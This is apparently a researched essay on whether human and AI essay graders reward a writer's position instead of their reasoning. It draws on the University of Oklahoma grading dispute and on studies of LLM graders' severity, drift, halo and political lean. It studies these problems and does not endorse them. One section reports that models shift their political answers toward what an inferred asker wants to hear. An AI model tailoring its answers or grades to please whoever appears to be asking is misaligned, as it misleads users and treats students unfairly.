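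In *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don't Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, the sociologist al-Gharbi (2019) writes that many conservative students hide their views because they fear for their marks, but he thinks the fear is mostly misplaced. He argues that instructors hate arguing about grades, unhappy students write bad teaching evaluations, and professors tend to put an undergraduate's opinions down to youth. He expects much more discrimination against doctoral applicants and colleagues, whose views can change a field. His argument is plausible for a lecturer who will see the student again, but it applies less well to the raters of a state test, who never meet the writers. Developers often use such raters' scores to train and check scoring software.

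### The University of Oklahoma essay

In late 2025, a dispute over a grade at the University of Oklahoma had serious consequences. Mel Curth, a graduate teaching assistant, had given a psychology student, Samantha Fulnecky, zero out of 25 for an essay that cited the Bible.

The assignment was worth 3% of the grade in a course on lifespan development. *The University of Oklahoma fired an instructor* (Hanna, 2025) reports that students had to write 650 words in response to a study of gender norms, popularity and bullying among middle-school pupils. The rubric called for a "thoughtful reaction" and invited students to agree or disagree with the article and explain why, according to KPRC (2025), a Texas television station. Fulnecky wrote that the premise frustrated her because, as she understands the Bible, there are only two genders. She called it "demonic" for society to promote any other view.

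Curth commented that the essay did not answer the assignment's questions, was inconsistent and put "personal ideology" ahead of evidence. Curth also called parts of it "offensive", but added, "Please note that I am not deducting points because you have certain beliefs." A second instructor, Waldron, also criticised the paper. IBTimes UK's *University of Oklahoma Professor Hits Back in Essay Row* quotes a comment that students on the course must support their ideas with "empirical evidence and higher-level reasoning", and says Waldron objected to the way Fulnecky dismissed psychological harm.

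Fulnecky appealed against the grade and filed a discrimination claim, according to OU Daily, the student newspaper. The university put Curth on leave and decided that the assignment would not count. On 22 December it announced that its investigation had found Curth was "arbitrary" in giving the zero. Hanna reported that the university fired Curth. A version from the Associated Press (2025) uses "removed" and quotes the university's statement that Curth "will no longer have instructional duties". Curth denied acting arbitrarily.

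Fulnecky's supporters said that Curth had punished her for being a conservative Christian. Writing for a conservative think tank in Oklahoma, Carter (2025) pointed out in *Pattern of anti-Christian bias?* that the guidelines did not specifically require empirical evidence. The Freedom From Religion Foundation (FFRF) told the university's president that the discrimination claim was baseless. Duke Law, which tracks disputes over campus speech, says the case led to a bill in the state legislature in January 2026.

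The zero is compatible with either account. Measuring viewpoint bias requires comparing two scores, and this case has only one. The comparison needs the score Curth would have given an essay that ignored the study just as thoroughly but argued the other side, perhaps by calling traditional gender roles evil based on the writer's own convictions. If that essay would also have received a zero, Curth was harsh but even-handed, whereas if it would have received 15, Fulnecky lost 15 points because of her position.

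The comments can't replace that second score, because a biased grader can sincerely write that beliefs played no part. "Offensive" might refer to the opinion or to the tone, which a grader can fairly consider if the rubric covers it. A word like "demonic" involves both. Waldron's criticism makes a personal grudge less likely, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both graders share.

The university's finding also leaves open whether the grader penalized the student's viewpoint. A zero does look too low for an essay that was at least on topic, when the instructions asked only for a thoughtful reaction. But an arbitrary grader might enforce an unstated requirement on everyone, or only on students with unwelcome opinions. The phrase "impermissible evaluative standards" in the university's statement could describe either.

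Curth's marks for the rest of the class would be better evidence. The case for bias would be strong if other students also gave opinions without evidence and those who welcomed the idea of multiple genders passed, and weak if everyone who ignored the article failed. But few classmates are likely to have written an essay close enough to Fulnecky's in tone and quality for a fair comparison.

### What human scores pass on to a model

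*Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, by Amorim, Cançado and Veloso, points out that developers usually design automated scoring models to imitate human raters, who may be biased. The paper assembles a set of essays with the raters' comments as well as their scores, so researchers can examine both. The Oklahoma case suggests that comments, like scores, will often be ambiguous.

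Unlike the older engines, a language model can detect a position, so it can learn to penalise one if developers train it on biased scores. Suppose one rater in four takes two points off every essay that opposes votes at 16, and the other three are fair. If one person rates each essay, a quarter of these essays lose two points and the rest lose nothing. A model trained on those scores to minimise squared error, without knowing who rated which essay, will predict the average and take half a point off every such essay. The total number of points lost is the same, but a student can no longer avoid the penalty by getting a different rater.

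The biases of raters with opposite leanings partly cancel out, so the net bias depends on the mix of raters. If three-quarters of the raters were liberal and a quarter conservative, about the split among Woodzicka's professors, and each group favoured its own side by 0.4 points, a model trained on their pooled scores would favour the liberal side by 0.2 points (0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4).

Human scores also matter when developers use them only to check a general-purpose model. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports that in randomised trials in 2023/2024, AI grades for short answers differed from instructors' grades by a tiny amount on average. The researchers say they did not design the trials to examine ideological skew, but they argue that a model has an advantage over people because it can regrade an answer with the same result and without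 knowing who wrote it.

Anonymous, consistent grading should help a student whose grader is tired or dislikes nose rings. It does nothing about viewpoint bias, because the essay still shows the writer's position and a consistent grader will repeat its bias. Close agreement with instructors doesn't rule out bias, since they may share it. An experiment the size of Woodzicka's could easily miss a bias of a third of a point on a six-point scale.

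## What do language models reward when they mark essays?

An LLM grader's marks can depend on spelling, formality, the wording of the request and the version of the model, as well as the quality of the reasoning. Any of these could look like viewpoint bias if the writers on one side of a question tend to be more skilled or more formal than those on the other. Most research on LLM graders hasn't varied the position an essay takes, but it shows what a fair test of viewpoint bias has to keep equal.

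### Marks pulled towards the middle

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models on scoring 5,269 essays by school pupils and by university students learning English. Each model received the essay question, the rubric and the essay, and returned a score with a short explanation. Two people had marked every school essay, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.72. No model's kappa with either of them was above 0.30. Correlations between the models' scores and the human scores were higher, reaching 0.57, so part of the disagreement came from how the models used the scale. But the models were also worse at ranking the essays than the human raters, whose scores correlated 0.72 with each other.

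The models generally scored weak essays higher than people did, and strong essays lower. Mathew and colleagues read the essays with the largest disagreements to find out why. The weak ones were often readable but short, with little support for their claims. People scored them very low, while the models scored them somewhat higher, often with comments that they addressed the prompt. Strong essays that had received full marks from people lost points with the models for small spelling or punctuation errors. This explanation comes from the researchers' own reading of selected essays, and they say they can't use their data to test whether people forgive small errors when the argument is well developed. If they are right, the models give too much credit for staying on topic and too little for developing an argument, which is the part of an essay closest to reasoning quality.

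Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found a similar pattern at university. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. According to the study's statistical model, ChatGPT would give about 66 out of 100 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked at 80. ChatGPT's average overall mark was never more than 7.3 points from the human average, but its marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above. For organisation, one of the seven criteria, they ranged from 37 below to 40 above.

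How the researchers presented the essays mattered almost as much. When GPT-5.1 Instant had only the rubric and marked each essay in a fresh chat, it averaged 3.6 points below the human marker. When it marked the essays one after another in the same chat, with the same rubric, it averaged 7.3 points above. That difference is enough to move the average essay from an upper second to a first. Giving the model examples of human marks and feedback improved its marking only modestly and inconsistently.

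The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a larger study with newer models, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The researchers tried many versions of the request on a fifth of the essays and kept the best one for each model. Even so, the AI matched the human degree class for only 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. It gave several points less to essays that people marked at 75, and several points more to those they marked at 50. The researchers suspect that the models did best at Cambridge because marks there varied least. A grader that gives nearly everything a middling mark will often be right where most essays are middling. *AI in university assessment*, ai@cam's summary of the same project, therefore advises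 universities to test AI marking on their own essays before using it.

The Cambridge team also found that the models gave more credit than people did for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. This seems to contradict Mathew and colleagues, whose models scored short essays too high, but both findings could be right because the models and tasks were different. Short essays by 13-year-olds are often undeveloped, and long university essays may just be padded.

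Part of the pull towards the middle could be a statistical illusion called regression to the mean. Suppose an essay deserves 70 but a generous marker gives it 80. A perfect grader would give it 70 and appear to be 10 points too harsh. Essays with very high marks have often had a generous marker, and those with very low marks a harsh one, so even a perfect grader would seem to mark the best work down and the worst work up. Kay and colleagues' study is especially prone to this effect, because a single academic marked each essay and the researchers then chose essays by those marks. But the effect is unlikely to explain their result. ChatGPT's marks rose only from 66 to 67 over a 30-point range of human marks, so if ChatGPT were a perfect grader, the human marks would have to be almost pure noise.

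Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, removed the illusion by sorting essays by one human rater's score and then comparing the models with a second rater, whose mistakes had no influence on the sorting. On two of four sets of school essays, all 11 models still compressed the range of scores. The effect vanished on a third set and mostly reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. The two sets where it persisted are the ones Mathew and colleagues used, which makes their finding more credible, but the effect clearly isn't universal.

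### Severity, halo and drift

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. Sunkavalli measured it in a preregistered audit, with the hypotheses and analysis methods fixed before data collection. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they did not reveal this difference in severity.

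The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they are an unreliable standard for judging any one model too harsh. The spread between models doesn't depend on those scores. On the English school essays, the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Eleven models will tend to spread out more than two humans because there are more of them, but after adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still estimated the models' spread at 8 to 15 times that of the humans.

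Differences this large change whether many essays pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Averaging several scores from the same model doesn't help much, because the average is more stable but no closer to the human score.

A model can mark harshly without viewpoint bias. If it takes 189 points off every essay, both sides lose the same amount, and the gap between their average scores stays the same. The loss no longer cancels out if different models mark different essays, which can happen without anyone at the school choosing it.

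Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. An LLM grader's standards can change overnight if the provider replaces the model. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, and Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Suppose a school asks students to argue for votes at 16 in the autumn and against it in the spring, and its grading software switches from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 in between. The spring essays would score about 133 points lower on average, even if they were just as good and neither model had any viewpoint bias.

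Agreement with human scores changed clearly in four of the five comparisons between versions, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that such changes would shift severity but leave agreement about the same. A school that keeps checking agreement therefore has some chance of noticing them. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and changes to the platform's software may account for part of the shifts.

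The audit's figures also depend on how the models were prompted. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed which models were harshest, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. The models also had to give a score without reasoning first, and Sunkavalli notes that graders that explain themselves before scoring may behave differently.

More recent models can disagree just as sharply. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams that an AI system conducted by chat and then graded. When the researchers had Claude Fable 5 regrade 40 of these exams, it matched the original grade on only 35% of them and gave the top grade to 2 students instead of 20. The change of model may not be the only cause, because Claude Fable 5 read each conversation as a whole and the original system graded turn by turn. The two researchers regraded ten cases themselves, and one was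 stricter than the other.

Halo occurs when one general impression affects several scores. For instance, a marker who admires an essay's ideas might score its grammar too high. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that LLM graders show at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. When models and people scored the same traits of the same essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the cheaper models.

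If a grader marks down an essay's argument because of its position, a halo effect could also lower the essay's scores for organisation and language. In a test with two essays that differ only in their position on votes at 16, a lower grammar score for one would therefore be a useful warning sign, because the grammar is equally good in both.

### Informal and non-native phrasing

An experiment that changes one feature of an essay and keeps the rest the same can show how that feature affects the mark. This is harder to learn by comparing models' marks with human ones. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard academic English. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing, while trying to preserve its content. Two models scored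 every version from 1 to 10. The table shows the average number of points lost with each change.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The request told both models to judge only content, and not to penalise grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English. This instruction didn't remove the penalties, and because every request included it, the experiment can't show whether it reduced them. The sample was small, and the researchers wrote the essays themselves. Turning a careful argument into slang can make it less precise, so some of the lost points may reflect real differences in content.

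Telling a grader to ignore the writer's position might fail in the same way, but an experiment on style can't establish that. Even without viewpoint bias, the penalties could produce a gap in scores between two sides. If students who support voting at 16 wrote more casually than those who oppose it, Llama 3.3 could give the supporters lower scores for their phrasing alone.

Programming answers, like the mathematics ones, lost little or nothing for the same changes in style. A grader can check whether *x* = 4, but has no such check for whether an essay is persuasive. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models on structured questions, essays and scientific plots in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*. They reached a related conclusion, that AI marking is valid to the extent that the marker can refer to definite criteria.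 It would therefore be less valid for essays on disputed questions, where the criteria leave most to judgement.

### Labels attached to the student

Telling a model about the student can change its comments even when the essay stays the same. In a Stanford experiment reported in *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders and asked for comments to help the student revise. Some requests included no information about the student, while others added a single sentence describing the student as, for example, Hispanic, female, unmotivated or learning English. The researchers then compared the comments to see which words became more common.

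The comments focused more on correct English when students were labeled Hispanic, and more on evidence and the structure of the argument when they were labeled white. Students labeled Black received more praise and less criticism. The words most typical of comments to these students made up about 1% of the feedback without the label and almost 3% with it. The corresponding figures for English learners were about 5% and 9%.

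Some of this may be good teaching. The request was for feedback that would best address the student's needs, and a teacher might reasonably use simpler language with a student who has a learning disability. It is much harder to see why a Hispanic student should hear more about grammar than a white student who wrote the same sentences. Few teachers would type a student's race into the request, but The Hechinger Report notes that many learning platforms already store details such as language status and past achievement, which an AI tool could use. Names associated with a particular race or gender also had a smaller and less consistent effect.

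Tan and colleagues measured the wording of comments, not scores, so their results don't show that any student would have received a lower mark. But comments affect the next draft, and in one example a label led the model to push a student towards one side's arguments. When the label said that the student was Asian, Llama 3.3 suggested drawing on this "cultural perspective" to argue that compulsory community service would take time away from academic work.

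### A group gap in ETS's data

Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, had GPT-4o score argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide as the human raters but was given no example essays and no information about the writers. The Hechinger Report described a draft of the research, which covered 13,121 essays. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o's average score was 2.8 and the human raters' was 3.7. GPT-4o's average was about 0.9 points lower than the human average for white, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students (3.2 against 4.3).

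Unlike an experiment on labels or phrasing, this evidence comes from essays that differed between groups. Asian American students wrote the best essays in the collection, according to the human scores. GPT-4o gave especially few top marks, awarding three 6s where people had awarded 732. The Hechinger Report suggests that this may have lowered Asian American students' scores more than other students' scores.

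The averages fit that explanation. Human raters scored Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall average (4.3 against 3.7), and GPT-4o scored them 0.4 points above its own average (3.2 against 2.8). If GPT-4o shrank every difference between essays by a third, it would produce the 0.4-point gap without responding to race or ethnicity. But the averages don't rule out bias, because the model could also have penalised some feature of the writing that was more common among Asian American students. The researchers said they did not know the cause.

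The same problem affects comparisons between positions. Suppose human raters give essays in favour of votes at 16 an average of 4.5, and essays against an average of 3.5, because stronger writers happened to argue in favour. A model that shrinks every difference by a third would put the two sides only 0.67 points apart, so it would appear to favour opponents by a third of a point relative to the human scores. Comparing model and human scores for each side would expose a hidden error in an older engine, but with an LLM grader it could give a false alarm unless the essays compared are of similar quality.

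A gap found in one system also does not carry over to the next. E-rater scored essays from mainland China higher than people did. The Hechinger Report mentions an experimental grader, built on the earlier language model BERT, that gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did on a reading test.

### Choosing the better of two essays

The most favourable results come from a different task, comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and chooses the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* contrasts this with absolute judgement, where a marker places one piece of writing in a category of a rubric. The company had first asked language models to mark pieces one at a time, but the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus.

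No More Marking then switched to having AI compare pairs of pieces. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 British secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices between pairs, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. Most disagreements involved pieces close together on the final scale, which runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved pieces more than 80 points apart. The company inspected the largest disagreements and blamed human error, such as a teacher put off by bad handwriting.

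*The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that two people comparing pieces of creative writing choose the same one about 85% of the time, and that an AI judge agrees with a person 82% to 83% of the time. Christodoulou and Wheadon run No More Marking, so they are testing their own product and deciding for themselves who was wrong when judges disagreed. Still, the study uses a very large number of teachers' decisions, and the AI's scores also reproduced the normal improvement in children's writing with age. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* reports a similar result for ranking students' answers to open questions, but less clear results when the model had to award points.

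Comparing essays in pairs might work better because a harsh judge and a lenient one can both choose the better essay, so severity doesn't affect the result. A judge's reluctance to use the top of a scale doesn't matter either, because the judge never gives a number.

Viewpoint bias, however, remains. In the usual statistical model, the chance that essay A beats essay B depends on the difference in their quality, *q*A − *q*B. Suppose a judge in effect adds a bonus *d* to every essay that supports votes at 16. The bonuses cancel if both essays support the change, but if only A does, the difference becomes *q*A + *d* − *q*B. The final scale puts every supporting essay *d* points too high relative to the opposing ones.

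Viewpoint bias might not show up in agreement rates. If half of all pairs matched an essay supporting a position with one opposing it, and the bias reversed one in twenty of those decisions, only 2.5% of all decisions would change. Agreement with teachers could then fall from 85% to 82.5% at worst, which is within the range that Christodoulou and Wheadon report. Their figures are for creative writing, which rarely argues for a side, so viewpoint bias is unlikely to explain them, but agreement that high on argumentative essays would not rule it out.

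Christodoulou writes that she has not found a way to cheat the AI judges. The company recommends that people do 10% of the judging so that two human judges see every piece. Christodoulou and Wheadon list gaming and washback among the questions they still have to study.

Researchers could use some existing collections for a first check for viewpoint bias. The ETS essays include answers on whether schools should allow mobile phones, and half of the essays in the Stanford experiment are letters to a principal about compulsory community service. Researchers could label each of these essays by the side it takes and compare the scores of similarly good essays on opposite sides. This would take little work beyond the labelling.

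## Why might a model score the position instead of the reasoning?

Language models have several tendencies that could lead an LLM grader to favour one side without anyone intending it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that asked models for opinions or tested their logic, so it does not directly show bias in grading.

### Models' political lean

Most measurements put chatbots left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models role-play political scenarios and rated their answers from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that this could be chance. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that every tested model's answers matched the positions of Germany's left-leaning parties more closely than those of its right-leaning ones, and that larger models leaned further left.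 *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found a left-libertarian tendency in larger models, but doesn't treat it as proof that every model has a stable preference.

A model's average position can hide strong views on particular topics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on bills from the US Congress and on Supreme Court cases, and answer survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan answers on opposing sides cancelled out. One model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. If such a model's grades followed its opinions, it would favour left-wing essays on one prompt and right-wing essays on another, so its average bias could be close to zero.

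A model's answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but took the opposite side on another statement about government assistance.

They depend even more on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model, when the request began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. Asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models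 chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models' usual left lean is partly an attempt to please an imagined researcher. They point out that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the Republican. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there were only six models and those that start further left have further to move. The shift itself is large and clear, though. Teachers who ask for grades seldom mention politics, but their requests might contain clues, such as the name of a religious school. If models adjust their grades as they adjust their opinions, two teachers could get different marks for the same essay.

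### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss votes

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), models showed a political lean on a questionnaire but not when they voted on real proposals. First, 66 models answered Smartvote, a set of 75 policy questions that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. Then nine leading models read official summaries of 48 proposals from federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026, and voted yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

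Barmettler ranked six parties from left to right and correlated each party's rank with how often a model agreed with it. A correlation of −1 would mean agreement fell steadily from left to right. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire but +0.34 on the referendums, where five agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its referendum votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

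The models may have memorized some of the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public on 98% of the proposals. Barmettler replies that knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model will match. But centrist parties are often on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist. Models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, but there were few such votes.

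Two models tended to reject change of any kind. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler suggests that left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that rejects proposals once it is given the trade-offs will seem to move to the right. A preference for existing law would also be viewpoint bias in an essay grader. A grader with that preference would favour essays against lowering the voting age to 16, while a left-leaning grader would probably favour essays in support.

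A grader's opinions can show which way it might be biased, but not whether it is. Most of the professors in Woodzicka and colleagues' experiment were liberal, but they did not clearly favour the student who looked liberal. A model could likewise say that 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote and still give equal marks to equally good essays for and against.

### Reward models

A chatbot first learns to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Later, developers often use a reward model, a second model that gives each possible response a number, and adjust the chatbot to produce responses with higher numbers. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one. If *r*A and *r*B are its scores for responses A and B, then

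chance that a person prefers A = exp(*r*A) / (exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)).

Only the difference between the reward model's scores for two responses matters, as in comparative judgement of essays. If response A scores 0.5 higher than response B, the model predicts a 62% chance that a person prefers A. If the people choosing tend to prefer responses that take one side, the reward model can learn that preference along with their preference for helpful or accurate responses.

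Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested for such a preference with paired statements. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. A reward model then scored every statement. They measured its lean as the average score of the left-leaning statements minus that of the right-leaning ones, divided by the standard deviation. All three publicly available reward models they tested leaned left.

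They then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: everyday facts, school science, facts from Wikipedia and questions about common misconceptions. They trained three sizes of model on each dataset, and left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations. Politics made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers had removed what they found. They also found that simple word patterns might explain the result for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

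These were small models by today's standards, and GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for one side. A single sentence contains hardly any reasoning, so a reward model can judge little besides the position and the wording. In a full essay, a preference of the same size might matter much less.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on newer reward models, and a related study complicates its result. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with how 60 groups of people had answered. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which a simple left lean would not predict. But the two methods measure different things. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will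 match any group whose opinions are evenly divided, even if it slightly prefers the left-wing answer each time.

Preferences can also come from pretraining, before anyone has rated a response. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. This suggests that a politically balanced panel of raters would not guarantee a balanced model, although the difference found here is not a left–right one.

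### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were true. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example:

- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

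The argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. Someone who calls it invalid because whales don't walk has judged the conclusion instead of the logic. The opposite mistake is to accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" as valid because its conclusion is true. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that mice, which also need water, are flowers.

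Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 arguments of this kind. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and believability pointed to the same answer than when they conflicted. Four of the strongest models had gaps below two points.

| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
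| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The largest gaps are misleading because the researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Its tendency to reject arguments would alone produce a gap of about 43 points, so belief explains little of its actual 47-point gap. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, which alone would have produced a gap of about −25 points. Its actual gap of −13.7 points suggests that it has some belief bias.

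Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They compared valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid with invalid:

content effect = ½ [(*A*valid, plausible − *A*valid, implausible) + (*A*invalid, implausible − *A*invalid, plausible)]

Each *A* is the model's accuracy on that kind of argument. A model that calls every argument invalid gets 0, because plausibility doesn't affect its answers. Qwen2.5-32B recognised all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. On invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 67.5% when it was plausible. Its content effect was therefore about 0.35. When the researchers told it to reason step by step before answering, the effect fell to about 0.10.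 For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

Small models may still have the problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating logic from content, found a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations from cases where a model judged an argument valid, then subtracted the average from cases where it judged one invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the model's judgements of single statements as true or false.

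The validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Validity had a similarity of at most 0.13 with the two comparison concepts, harmlessness and category membership. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its verdict on whether an argument was valid, so the link is causal. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the link comes from the training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

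Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without significantly reducing this overlap. The models apparently still mixed the two ideas, but the mixing caused fewer mistakes. The experiments covered only open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest commercial models represent validity.

A similar overlap can affect judgements of quality unrelated to truth, such as grammar. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of 68 sentences, which described 17 good and bad deeds in four versions each, with different numbers of errors. People's grammar ratings were unrelated to the deed's morality. But on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar, and gave a correct sentence about paying for clean water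 9.29. The effect appeared largely in open models and not in the closed commercial ones.

This is the closest of these experiments to viewpoint bias, because the models were scoring writing quality and the content changed their scores. If a grader treats opposing or supporting abortion as a moral wrong, the essay could lose marks even for language, much like a halo effect. However, almost everyone considers abandoning children wrong, and a disputed position might have a much weaker effect.

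A grader also has to judge different things in an essay than in a syllogism. Hardly any essay on the voting age is deductively valid, because its reasons only make the conclusion more likely. The grader must decide whether the premises are acceptable and the reasons sufficient, and it is proper for its other beliefs to influence that decision to some extent. Belief bias becomes viewpoint bias only if a model finds one side's conclusion more believable, which a political lean could cause, and that belief then affects how it judges the reasons. The research supports each step separately, but none of these experiments tested them together.

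### Bias, facts or the aims of training

People who accept that models lean left disagree about whether this is a fault. Some think models lean left on questions where the evidence supports the left's position. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, points out that a model trained to be honest will reject denials of climate change and vaccine effectiveness, which are more common on the far right. Giving such claims equal weight would make the model look neutral but be less honest. Some of the penalties a model gives when grading could therefore be fair responses to false premises.

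Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. For 878 of these findings, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, and the published result matched one side's. Commercial models were correct 72.5% of the time when the evidence favoured intervention and 64.1% when it favoured markets. The gap was wider for open models, at 14.2 points. If the models were following only the evidence, they should have been about equally accurate on both kinds of finding.

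Part of this gap could come from sensible guessing. The evidence favoured intervention in 58% of the 878 cases, and the models' predictions leaned that way by about the same amount. A forecaster who knew only the overall pattern would also do worse on the exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, however, did slightly better when the evidence favoured markets. Even a sensible guess can be unfair to a student. Someone who correctly argues that a particular regulation reduced employment could lose marks because regulations of that kind usually don't.

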